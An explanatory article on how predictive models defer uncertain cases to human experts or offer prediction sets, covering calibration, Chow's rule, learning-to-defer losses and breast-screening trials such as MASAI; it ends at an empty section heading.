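# Deferring to human experts when a model is uncertain, and letting them choose from prediction sets

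## Deferral and prediction sets in outline

Deferral and prediction sets are two ways for a predictive model and a person to share a decision when the model is uncertain. In deferral, the model passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. A prediction set is a list of the answers that the model identifies as plausible for a case. The list varies in length from case to case, and the person uses it to make the decision. Researchers have proposed both methods for work such as medical diagnosis, where a model may be right most of the time but still be wrong too often to work alone. They call the person who decides the expert, although in many experiments the experts are members of the public recruited online.

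### Scores and probabilities

Most of this work concerns classifiers, models that assign each case to one of a fixed list of categories, or labels. In an invented example, a patient sends a photograph of a rash to an online clinic, and a classifier returns five scores: eczema 0.46, psoriasis 0.31, ringworm 0.15, lichen planus (an itchy inflammatory rash) 0.05 and drug rash (a reaction to a medicine) 0.03. The classifier is a neural network that first computes a raw number z for each label. Its last step, a function called softmax, divides exp(z) for each label by the sum of exp(z) over all the labels, so the scores add up to 1.

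A model's scores can add up to 1, as probabilities do, without matching how often its labels are right, as Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. A score can be read as a probability when it is calibrated, so that, for example, labels given a score of 70% are right 70% of the time. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write this condition for the model's top answer as P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, where Ŷ is the predicted label, Y the true label and P̂ the score. They measure how far a model departs from it with the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by score, takes the gap in each group between the average score and the share correct, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

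Calibration describes groups of cases. If the eczema score is calibrated, then among many photographs with a top score near 0.46, the top label is right in about 46%, and calibration guarantees nothing more about this patient. Calibration also doesn't make a model useful. A classifier that ignored the photograph and gave every patient the clinic's overall rates of each disease would be perfectly calibrated.

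Raw scores are often too high, and one reason is the way networks learn. Training penalises the network by the negative logarithm of the score it gave to the true label. Once the network ranks the right label first for nearly every training photograph, it can still reduce the penalty by raising those labels' scores from 0.90 to 0.99. On new photographs it makes more mistakes, but the scores stay high. Guo and colleagues found that this problem was worse in larger networks, though they did not claim a cause. One of their networks, which sorted small photographs into 100 classes, had a calibration error of 16.53%. They reduced it to 1.26% with temperature scaling, which divides every z by a single number T, fitted on held-out cases, before the softmax. With T = 2, the eczema score in the example would fall from 0.46 to about 0.34. The order of the five labels would not change, so the model's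 accuracy would stay the same.

That was in 2017, and overconfidence is no longer the rule everywhere. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that newer image networks were underconfident on ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs. This finding did not fully hold on four collections of medical images, including one of skin lesions. Temperature scaling also became unreliable under distribution shift, when new cases differ systematically from those used to fit the correction. On badly distorted images, it sometimes made the scores worse. Models that answer in words can also state their confidence in words. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) tested such statements from models that take both images and text and found most of the models still overconfident, with OpenAI's o3 an exception.

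### Four ways to divide the work

In the simplest arrangement, the model decides. The clinic's software sends the patient a diagnosis of eczema, and nobody looks at the photograph. That is a poor choice in this case, because a diagnosis with a calibrated probability of 0.46 is wrong more often than right. For a photograph scored 0.98, letting the model decide may be the best policy. Hullman and colleagues argue that full automation should give the best decisions when the person has no relevant information that the model lacks, though a clinic may refuse it for reasons of liability. But the doctor often knows more. For example, if a patient mentions starting an antibiotic last week, the doctor has good reason to put the probability of a drug rash far above the model's 0.03.

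More commonly, the model advises and the doctor decides. The doctor sees "eczema, 46%" beside the photograph and makes the final diagnosis. To do this well, the doctor must be able to diagnose rashes and also judge when the model's diagnosis is better than their own. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that people who can't judge when to trust the model may be better off without its advice.

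People are not good at it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets from studies published between 2019 and 2024, with 1,229 people ranging from dermatologists to paid online workers, all choosing between two answers. When the AI disagreed with a person's first answer and was right, the person switched in 34% of cases. When it disagreed and was wrong, the person switched in 20%. Someone with no ability at all to tell good advice from bad would switch equally often in both situations, so a gap of 14 points is not much. A second person who judged the same case without seeing the advice sided with the AI's correct answer 71% of the time. Many people, then, could reach the right answer independently but would not move to it from a first answer of their own. (Those second judges also sided with the AI's wrong answers about half the time, so independence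 has its price.)

Berger and colleagues give a formula that shows what such habits cost. Let the person alone be right with probability p and the AI with probability a, let their errors be independent, and let h and f be the rates at which the person switches to correct and to incorrect opposing advice. The advised person's accuracy is then

pa + p(1 − a)(1 − f) + (1 − p)ah.

If a person is right 75% of the time, an AI is right 80% of the time, and h and f take their measured values of 0.34 and 0.20, the advised person is right 78.8% of the time. That is better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. To overtake the AI, the person would have to accept more than 40% of the correct opposing advice. A better model does not solve the problem, because with an AI that is right 95% of the time and the same h and f, the advised person is right only about 82% of the time. People may rely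 more on a model they know to be that accurate, but they would have to rely on it much more to overtake it.

Deferral and prediction sets both try to take this judgement off the person's hands.

Under deferral, a rule fixed in advance decides who handles the case. For example, if the clinic lets the model answer only when its top score exceeds 0.70, the photograph goes to the doctor with no diagnosis attached. The doctor has to diagnose it unaided, but doesn't have to weigh the model's diagnosis against their own. Whoever designs the rule, rather than the doctor, must judge when to trust the model. Deferral also fills the doctor's queue with the harder photographs and discards useful information from the model. Here, the doctor isn't told that the model's scores made lichen planus and drug rash look unlikely.

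A prediction set keeps that information. With a cut-off of 0.10, the doctor would see eczema, psoriasis and ringworm, and would have to distinguish three conditions instead of five. On a clearer photograph, the same cut-off might leave a singleton, a set with one answer. In practice, a statistical procedure determines the cut-off so that a chosen share of the sets contains the true answer. A plain set doesn't show scores, so eczema at 0.46 and ringworm at 0.15 look equally likely. Sets are of little use when there are only two possible answers, because any set that isn't a singleton contains both.

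How much judgement a prediction set spares the doctor depends on whether the doctor may answer from outside it. Straitouri and colleagues require the expert to choose from the set, which is called strict use, because under lenient use, where the expert may also give other answers, good results again depend on the expert's sense of when to trust the system. A drawback of strict use is that a doctor who is sure the patient on the antibiotic has drug rash could not enter that diagnosis, because it is not among the three labels in the set. Strict use includes the other arrangements as extreme cases, since a set with one label leaves the decision to the model and a set with all five leaves it to the doctor.

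Ideas like these appeared in work on automation before they were applied to neural networks. *Automation* (2003), design guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, ranks levels of automation from no assistance to full autonomy. The level that "narrows the selection down to a few" is one step below suggesting a single alternative. For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, the guidance advises going no further than suggesting a preferred alternative. It sets that limit by kind of task, whereas deferral and prediction sets vary the amount of help from case to case.

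### What counts as an improvement

Much of this research aims for complementarity, where the person and the model together do better than either does alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats it as a yes-or-no property of a particular way of working on a particular task and dataset. The joint answer may be one that neither first proposed. For example, a doctor who suspects ringworm and a model that predicts eczema may together arrive at psoriasis.

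Complementarity is a demanding standard, and studies often report something weaker. Suppose that dermatologists diagnose 60% of photographs correctly unaided, 68% when they see the model's top answer and 70% when they see prediction sets, while the model alone gets 74%. Prediction sets raise the dermatologists' accuracy by ten points compared with no help, but by only two points compared with the top answer, which might not justify the work of building the sets. Dermatologists with prediction sets are also four points less accurate than the model alone. A paper could truthfully report the ten-point gain and still mislead readers about what the sets achieved.

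The answers differ in the same way across the wider literature on people working with AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read papers on generative AI, and combined 1,955 measured effects from 420 of them. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the effects came with a measurement of the AI alone, and in those the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35 standard deviations. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), an earlier review by the same team, found the same pattern for mostly older kinds of AI. These are averages over very different experiments, and few of the underlying studies can be used to assess complementarity.

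*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) breaks down the 2024 results by whether the person or the AI was stronger alone. When the person was stronger, the combination outperformed the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was stronger, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. Yet the 2026 analysis found that people improved more over working unaided when the AI was stronger. These findings are compatible because a stronger AI gives the person more help but is also harder for the combination to beat.

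Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, reanalysed seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The AI was simulated in five of the studies. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee lesions, MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% |
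| Heart traces, ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% |
| Spinal fractures, X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% |
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% |
| Small-bowel lesions, endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 83% | 80% | 84% |
| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% |

The clinicians improved on their unaided accuracy in all seven studies. They reached complementarity in the three studies where, unaided, they were more accurate than the AI. The largest gain, on spinal X-rays, comes from a study with only seven orthopaedists and twelve images.

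Campagner and colleagues also show when the pair does better than either member alone, provided it always keeps an answer on which the person and the AI agree. The pair beats the person if the person's switches to the AI's answer are right more often than wrong, and it beats the AI if the person's refusals to switch are right more often than wrong. In the knee study, the clinicians switched correctly 46 times and incorrectly 21 times, so they did better with the AI than without it. They kept their own answer correctly 202 times and incorrectly 238 times, so they did worse than the AI alone. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and warn that a strong AI can suppress human correction. Their counts suggest a different problem, because in all four studies that fell short, the clinicians kept their own answer in at least two thirds of the disagreements and were wrong more often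 than right when they did.

Better models may make complementarity rarer. In the mathematical model of *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), complementarity is possible only when the AI is strong enough to help the person but not strong enough to replace them, and that range narrows as the two rely on more of the same information. A clinic that is free to automate should therefore give heavy weight to the comparison with the model alone. If the law or the clinic requires a doctor to decide, the useful comparison is between different aids.

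## When a model should hand a case to a person

A deferral rule weighs the harm of a wrong answer against the time a person would spend on the case. The oldest such rule comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) treated reading as a statistical decision, assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. Chow (1970) then examined the trade-off between errors and rejections. Researchers still call the result Chow's rule.

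### Chow's rule

Suppose that a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and handing a case over costs c. If the model's top answer is right with probability p, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p. Handing over costs c whatever the case. Answering is cheaper when 1 − p is below c, so the model should answer only when p is at least 1 − c. (At exactly 1 − c the two choices cost the same.)

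With c = 0.2, the model answers only if its top probability is at least 0.8. For the rash photograph sent to the online clinic, the top probability is 0.46 for eczema, so the estimated chance of error is 0.54 and the case goes to the doctor. A photograph with a top probability of 0.98 stays with the model. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) also allows c to vary from case to case. A clinic with one doctor on duty at night could set c at 0.4 after midnight, and the model would then answer if its top probability was at least 0.6.

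*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the general form of the rule, which allows for some errors being worse than others. The model finds the answer with the lowest expected loss and hands the case over if that loss is more than c. Suppose that missing a drug rash has a loss of 10 and any other mistake has a loss of 1. For one photograph, the model gives eczema a probability of 0.90, drug rash 0.05 and the other three conditions 0.05 together. Answering "eczema" then has an expected loss of 0.05 × 10 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.55, and every other answer has a higher one. The doctor should see this patient, although the top probability is well above 0.8.

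### Setting the threshold on held-out data

Often nobody can set a sensible penalty for handing a case to a person. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, where it is hard to say how large the penalty should be when the autopilot disengages and the driver has to take over. A designer may find it easier to say how many errors are acceptable, or how many cases the staff can handle.

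In selective prediction, a model may decline to answer, and its performance is described by its answer rate and its error rate on the cases it answers. Raising the score required to answer lowers the answer rate, and also lowers the error rate if the model's scores rank its right answers above its wrong ones. Franc and colleagues proved that the same kind of rule serves three different goals: minimising total loss, answering as many cases as possible within an error limit, and making as few errors as possible at a fixed answer rate. Under this rule, the model answers when the expected loss of its answer is below a cut-off, and a weighted coin toss decides cases that fall exactly on it.

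Setting the answer rate is simple. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes the usual method, which sets the threshold at a percentile of the scores on held-out cases. To answer 70% of cases, the clinic scores a few thousand old photographs, without needing their correct diagnoses, and puts the threshold at the 30th percentile.

Choosing a threshold to meet an error limit requires cases with known diagnoses and some allowance for luck. If 1,000 held-out cases pass a threshold and the model gets 10 of them wrong, the observed error rate is 1%, but a model with a true rate of 2% would sometimes do as well. Geifman and El-Yaniv use the highest true error rate that could plausibly produce so few mistakes, which here is about 2.4% if the designer accepts a 0.1% chance that this estimate is too low. Their procedure sorts the held-out cases by score and searches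 for a threshold at which the estimate just meets the limit. Because the search tries several thresholds, it divides the 0.1% among them.

A test of the procedure used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a network with an error rate of about 6.5% when it answered every case. The test used about 5,000 photographs to set the threshold and another 5,000 to check it.

| Error limit | Error rate on new photographs | Answer rate |
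|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.9% | 96.0% |
| 3% | 2.6% | 89.7% |
| 2% | 1.5% | 84.7% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 78.6% |

The error rate stayed within the limit each time. The answer rate fell faster as the limit got tighter. It dropped by about three points per point of error when the limit went from 5% to 3%, and by six when the limit went from 2% to 1%.

### Comparing the model with the expert

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every handover, as if the person did equally well on every case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) dropped that assumption in *Predict Responsibly* and called the resulting approach learning to defer. They imagine a melanoma detector that is often wrong about melanomas without pigment. It is very uncertain about those cases, so Chow's rule would send them to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the handover adds errors.

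A better rule is to estimate how likely the model is to get the case wrong and how likely the expert is, and to defer when the expert's probability of error plus a penalty for asking is lower than the model's. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that this rule gives the fewest errors when the penalty is zero. The table shows three invented cases in which the penalty is 0.05.

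| Model's expected error | Expert's expected error | Expert's error plus asking | Chow's rule, c = 0.2 | Comparison rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.15 | defer | defer |
| 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.65 | defer | answer |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.07 | answer | defer |

The two rules disagree on two of the three cases. In one, the expert's expected error is 0.60, so the model should keep the case even though it is more likely wrong than right. In the other, the model's expected error is only 0.10, but the expert is reliable enough to justify asking by a small margin. If the penalty for asking were 0.10, the model should keep that case too.

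The expert's expected error has to be an average over everything the model can't see, such as an antibiotic the patient recently took. For the rash photograph, this is the share of patients with similar photographs whom the doctor would misdiagnose. The system can therefore benefit from the doctor's extra knowledge without having it, as long as it can learn from past cases which kinds of photograph the doctor diagnoses well.

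Madras and colleagues also wanted deferral to reduce bias. If the doctor is biased against one group of patients, the model should defer less often on that group. But the combined system can be less fair than either the model or the expert alone. Mozannar and Sontag simulated the moderation of tweets and measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.23 for the classifier and 0.03 for the simulated expert. It rose to 0.45 under a rule that sent each tweet to whichever of the two had the higher confidence.

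### Training a model to defer

The two error probabilities have to be estimated from data. A straightforward method is to train a classifier, train a second model to predict whether the expert will be right, and compare their outputs. Mozannar and Sontag object that the classifier is then fitted partly to cases that the expert will take anyway. They describe a population with two groups, where the expert is perfect on the larger group and the classifier can only draw one straight line between the labels. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and may separate the labels in neither. One trained together with the deferral rule can fit the smaller group well, because the expert handles the larger one.

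Joint training should minimise the total number of errors made by the model on the cases it keeps and by the expert on the cases it defers. A network can't learn from that count directly, because training adjusts the network's weights in small steps and a small step usually leaves the count unchanged, so the count doesn't show which way to adjust them. Researchers instead use a smoother substitute called a surrogate loss.

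Madras and colleagues had the network output a probability of deferring, and used it to weight the network's loss against the expert's. When Mozannar and Sontag tried a version of this loss on CIFAR-10, the network never deferred. As the network fitted the training photographs, its own loss fell towards zero while the expert's stayed the same, so keeping a case always gave a lower loss than deferring it.

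Their alternative treats "defer" as one more label. The network has an output for each diagnosis and one for deferral, and a softmax turns them into shares q that add up to 1. If y is the true label and m the expert's answer, the loss on a training case is

−log q(y) − [m = y] · log q(defer),

where [m = y] is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. When the expert was wrong, the second term disappears and the network trains like an ordinary classifier. When the expert was right, raising either share reduces the loss, and the two compete because the total is fixed. After training, the system defers if the "defer" share is at least as large as the largest share for a diagnosis.

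If the expert is right with probability e, the loss is lowest when each label's share is its true probability divided by 1 + e and the "defer" share is e/(1 + e). For the rash photograph and a doctor with e = 0.90, eczema's share is 0.46/1.90 = 0.24 and the "defer" share is 0.90/1.90 = 0.47, so the system defers. With e = 0.40, the shares are 0.33 and 0.29, so the model answers. The comparison rule makes the same decisions when there is no penalty for asking.

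Researchers call this agreement consistency, meaning that whatever minimises the surrogate loss also makes the best possible deferral decisions. The guarantee is limited because it assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any function. In *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) distinguish consistency from a property that fits real networks better: if some setting of the network would make no errors together with the expert, minimising the loss should find such a setting. The 2020 loss can fail to do this, as a later paper by Mozannar and others showed, and Mao and colleagues constructed losses for several experts that succeed.

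In the 2020 experiments, the "defer" label helped most when data was scarce. With simulated experts who recognised some of the ten CIFAR-10 classes perfectly and guessed on the rest, the label beat the two-model method by about one percentage point on average. With only 2,000 training photographs and an expert who recognised five classes, the system was right 70.1% of the time, against 62.3% for the two-model method.

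### Usable estimates and fixed models

The shares produced by this loss are awkward to use as probabilities. The ideal "defer" share is e/(1 + e), where e is the expert's chance of being right, so a designer can recover e by dividing the share by one minus the share. But nothing keeps the share below one half, and above one half the formula gives a chance greater than 100%. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found such values for 39.4% of the test photographs in a CIFAR-10 simulation. A clinic that wanted to add its own cost of asking the expert after training could not sensibly use these values.

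Verma and Nalisnick replaced the shared softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each label and another for whether the expert is right. Their loss is also consistent, and the change did not reduce accuracy. Their estimate of the chance that the expert is right had a calibration error of 3.0%, compared with 7.6% for the older method after they capped its impossible values at 1.

Many organisations now use a model they can't retrain. *A Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer Approach for Multi-Task Learning* (2024) attributes the growth of two-stage methods to large pretrained models. These methods leave the model as it is and train only a router, which decides who answers. Mao and colleagues treat the fixed model as one of several candidates. Each candidate has a penalty that may include its errors and its running expenses, and the router tries to pick the one with the lowest penalty for each case.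 Because the model is fixed, it can't learn to specialise in the cases the expert finds hard.

With several experts, even a consistent loss can train a model badly. If six of eight experts get a training case right, the "defer"-label loss has one term for the true label and six for the experts, so the case carries seven times the weight it would in ordinary training. Cases that most experts get right tend to be easy, so close decisions get relatively less weight. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) analyses this loss and four later ones. One of the later ones credits a single correct expert per case, which stops the multiplication but pushes down the scores of all the other correct experts. As a result, the system can stop deferring to a specialist in a rare condition.

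Their solution uses a softmax for the labels and a separate yes-or-no output for each expert, so the network directly estimates the quantities used in the comparison rule. It was the only method they tested that stayed stable as they added experts, kept using rare specialists and beat the classifier alone on all three real datasets. Losses had become increasingly elaborate over six years, but this solution is fairly close to the original idea of estimating both sides and comparing them, except that one network now learns both.

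### Data on the expert

All of these methods learn from cases labeled with both the true answer and the expert's answer. The true answer must come from a source more reliable than the expert, such as a biopsy. The "defer"-label loss can use a record of whether the expert was right instead of the expert's answer.

Experts rarely have time to label a whole training set. Mozannar and Sontag tested a way to use fewer expert labels on CIFAR-10H, which records the answers of about fifty online workers for each of 10,000 photographs. They simulated a typical worker, who was right 95.2% of the time, and used the worker's answers on 5,000 photographs to train a model that predicted the worker's mistakes. They then used that model to predict mistakes on 50,000 more photographs and trained the full system on all the data. The full system was right 96.3% of the time, while the two-model method reached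 95.1%, no better than the worker alone.

*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) describes a deferral system that needed as few as 20 labelled cases per expert. One network, shared by all the experts, turns a few of an expert's past answers into a numerical profile and uses it to predict how that expert would do on other images. Those predictions are then used to train the deferral system, and the profile lets it adjust to new experts. As the number of labelled cases grew, performance approached that of a system trained on complete expert labels. But the experts were simulated, and each was always right on a fixed set of classes and always wrong on the others. Two examples per class reveal much about an expert like that, but many more would be needed to profile a doctor who misses faint rashes of every kind.

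Once a system is in use, it gets new data on how the expert answers only from the cases it defers. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies this problem for a language model backed by busy human experts, whose answers arrive late. The system may have to defer some cases mainly to learn from them, even though the experts already have a queue.

### Misleading scores and unfamiliar cases

Chow's rule assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate. Suppose that photographs scored 0.85 are right only 70% of the time. With c = 0.2, the model answers them at an expected loss of 0.30 each, compared with 0.20 for handing them over. An underconfident model makes the opposite mistake and sends the doctor cases it could have settled. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that a single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities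 are wrong, and proposed a different threshold for each class. A clinic whose model is overconfident about eczema but not psoriasis could require a score of 0.90 for eczema and 0.80 for psoriasis.

A threshold set on held-out data is less vulnerable to overconfidence, because the designer directly measures the error rate among cases that score above it. If every score is too high but the scores still rank the cases well, the threshold ends up higher. This holds only while new cases resemble the held-out ones, and Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee depends on the same condition. A new camera or a different mix of patients can change both the scores and their ranking, and temperature scaling fitted on the old cases may not correct the scores.

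Comparing the model with the expert doesn't remove the problem, and may make it worse, because a network also estimates the doctor's accuracy from the photograph. On an unfamiliar photograph, that estimate may be as poor as the diagnosis, even if the doctor would find the case easy.

### Experts who tire, and experts who get help

People's accuracy can also change during a working day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy patients correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. In the CIFAR-10H data, they also found nine online workers who passed the attention checks but whose accuracy dropped by more than ten points between the first and second halves of a session.

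An ordinary deferral system has one fixed estimate of the expert's accuracy for each kind of case. Mou and colleagues added a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one case to the next, and fed it whether the expert's latest known answer was right. They tested it with simulated experts whose accuracy followed the recorded ups and downs of three CIFAR-10H workers. The whole system's accuracy rose from 90.4% to 93.7% for the worker with the sharpest decline, and from 91.5% to 93.7% and from 93.9% to 94.8% for the other two. The gains were similar when they replayed each worker's 200 real answers, although the smallest gain could not be distinguished from chance.

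Most of the improvement came from learning the usual course of a session. Withholding all feedback on the expert's results lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when the simulated expert had an unexpected bad spell, but still added no more than about 0.6 points. A hospital might therefore get much of the benefit from a timetable of when its radiologists tend to tire, without keeping a running score on each of them. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use such scores to monitor staff. They also tested a simulated radiologist on chest X-rays and found clear gains. However, they had exaggerated the fatigue to tell the methods apart, so the size of those gains is weak evidence of what to expect on a real ward.

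The expert may also do better with more information, such as a blood test or a relevant document, but this has a price too. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) let the system choose the expert and the extra information together. The best rule finds which information, if any, gives each expert the lowest expected loss, counting the price of the information, and then picks the expert with the lowest loss.

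Learning the two choices with separate losses and multiplying those losses can lead the system to pick the wrong expert. In one of the paper's examples, expert A has an expected cost of 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, while expert B has an expected cost of 0.20 either way. The right choice is A without extra information. But one natural form of the combined loss ranks each expert by twice the square root of the product of the two costs, which gives 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B. The system picks B because A's score includes the 0.90 for an option that A would never use. The paper's method avoids this error and can learn from records where some of the extra information is missing. However, it requires seeing how each expert answers with the information that was acquired. This is easy when the experts are other models, but a doctor would have to diagnose the same patient repeatedly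 and would remember the patient.

### Language models and agents

A language model can say that it doesn't know, or ask a question, without a separate deferral rule. To do this well, it needs a usable signal of when it is likely to be wrong. Agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks by planning, searching and using other software, need this signal while they are still working. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents' stated confidence predicted success, using four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. Stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the current step number.

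The agents were also overconfident late in their tasks, but Lin and colleagues could not see this when they averaged over all stages. A designer who set one confidence threshold from such an average would let too many late mistakes through. Separate thresholds for early and late steps would be safer.

Even perfectly calibrated confidence in each step is not enough to decide whether to trust the whole task. Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which must go right, and each is right 95% of the time. The agent finishes correctly in about 36% of attempts if the errors are independent, but in 95% if they all fall in the same few attempts. Lin and colleagues found that step errors in real agent runs are linked, so multiplying the step probabilities gives the wrong chance of success for the task.

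When an agent works through many steps, the timing of a request for help matters more than it does when a model classifies a single photograph. An agent that deletes the wrong files at step 3 gains little by asking for help at step 40, however uncertain it has become by then. Lin and colleagues argue for estimating how much an intervention now would improve the outcome, which may be very little even when failure is likely. This applies the comparison rule at every step, so the agent should ask when a person's help is worth more than the interruption.

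## Results of sending the uncertain cases to people

Most tests of deferral rules use old records of cases that people have already read. Researchers take the model's answer for the cases the rule assigns to the model and the person's recorded answer for the cases it defers, then count the errors. This assumes that people would have given the same answers if they had known a model was sorting their work and had received only the hard cases. In breast screening, researchers have also measured what radiologists do when a model sorts their cases this way.

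In much of Europe, two radiologists read every screening mammogram. They may discuss a doubtful one in a consensus meeting, and if they still suspect cancer, the clinic recalls the woman for more tests. Screening finds cancer in only about six women per 1,000, so most of the images they read are normal, and many countries are short of radiologists.

### Simulations on old mammograms

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated a rule with two thresholds. Their model gave each mammogram a score between 0 and 1. The system classed mammograms scoring below the lower threshold as normal and those above the upper one as suspicious, and used a radiologist's original decision for the rest. The main test used 2,793 mammograms with cancer and 80,058 normal ones, from two German screening sites that had supplied no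 training data.

| | Cancers flagged (sensitivity) | Healthy women cleared (specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Model alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Two-threshold rule | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The model was less accurate than a radiologist over all the mammograms but more accurate on those with very low or very high scores, so the two together did better than either alone. The model correctly cleared 63% of mammograms without a radiologist. A different pair of thresholds raised sensitivity by 6.1 points over the radiologist's, but specificity fell by 2.4 points and the system cleared only 44.5% of mammograms.

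The records contained only cancers that the original screening had found, so the simulation did not test the rule on cancers that both radiologists missed. It also compared the rule with a single radiologist rather than with two radiologists and a consensus meeting. Vara, the company that makes the model, funded the study.

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes a system called CoDoC, published in *Nature Medicine* the following year. CoDoC leaves the diagnostic model unchanged and applies the comparison rule, deferring to clinicians where they are more often right than the model. It uses past cases to estimate how often each is right, as a function of the model's score alone. Because the data contain few cancers, many pairs of deferral thresholds look equally good, so CoDoC narrows the choice by smoothing its estimates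 across neighbouring scores.

The British test set covered 25,856 women, of whom 414 had a cancer confirmed within 39 months, including cancers that the original readers had missed. Two readers, with a third to settle disagreements, had a sensitivity of 67.6% and a specificity of 96.1%. When CoDoC deferred to the same process, sensitivity was 68.3% and specificity was 96.9%, and clinicians had 66% less work. The share of healthy women with a false alarm fell by about a fifth, from 3.9% to 3.1%, although the paper's summary gives 25%.

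On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false alarms for three of five commercial systems. For the other two, Dvijotham and colleagues showed that no deferral rule using the score could have brought a significant improvement. All of these results come from old records, and Google DeepMind (2023) described the settings as "hypothetical".

### The Swedish trial

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a simpler rule on women who came for screening in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. It randomly assigned them to AI-supported or standard reading. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI.

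*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers detected, recalls and workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that were found before the next round or within two years of the last one.

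| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalls that found no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, but the plausible range runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. That range stays below the 20% rise the researchers had decided in advance to accept. The trial therefore shows that the lighter workload did not cause a large increase in interval cancers, but it does not show that AI reduced them.

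Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity was higher with AI, at 80.5% against 73.8%. Two random groups of this size should contain about the same number of cancers, but the cancers found at screening plus the interval cancers total about 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Chance may explain part of the gap. The rest would be extra cancers that radiologists found in the AI group, either of a kind that remained undetected in the control group or of a kind that would never have caused harm. Finding harmless cancers raises sensitivity without benefiting anyone.

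The trial tested a rule for allocating readers together with AI support for those readers. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that radiologists saw every risk score, and for scores of 8 to 10 they also saw marks on suspicious areas. Their instructions were to recall the women with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Every mammogram in the control group had two readers, so removing second readers is very unlikely to explain the extra cancers detected. The scores, marks and instructions are more likely explanations. The allocation rule accounts for the saving in work.

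MASAI used one AI product at one reading centre, where most of the 16 radiologists were experienced. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, published in January 2026, compared the trial's version with a newer one on old mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. But it gave that score to 44.5% of interval cancers, about the same as before, so under MASAI's rule most of those would still have had only one reader.

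### The German screening programme

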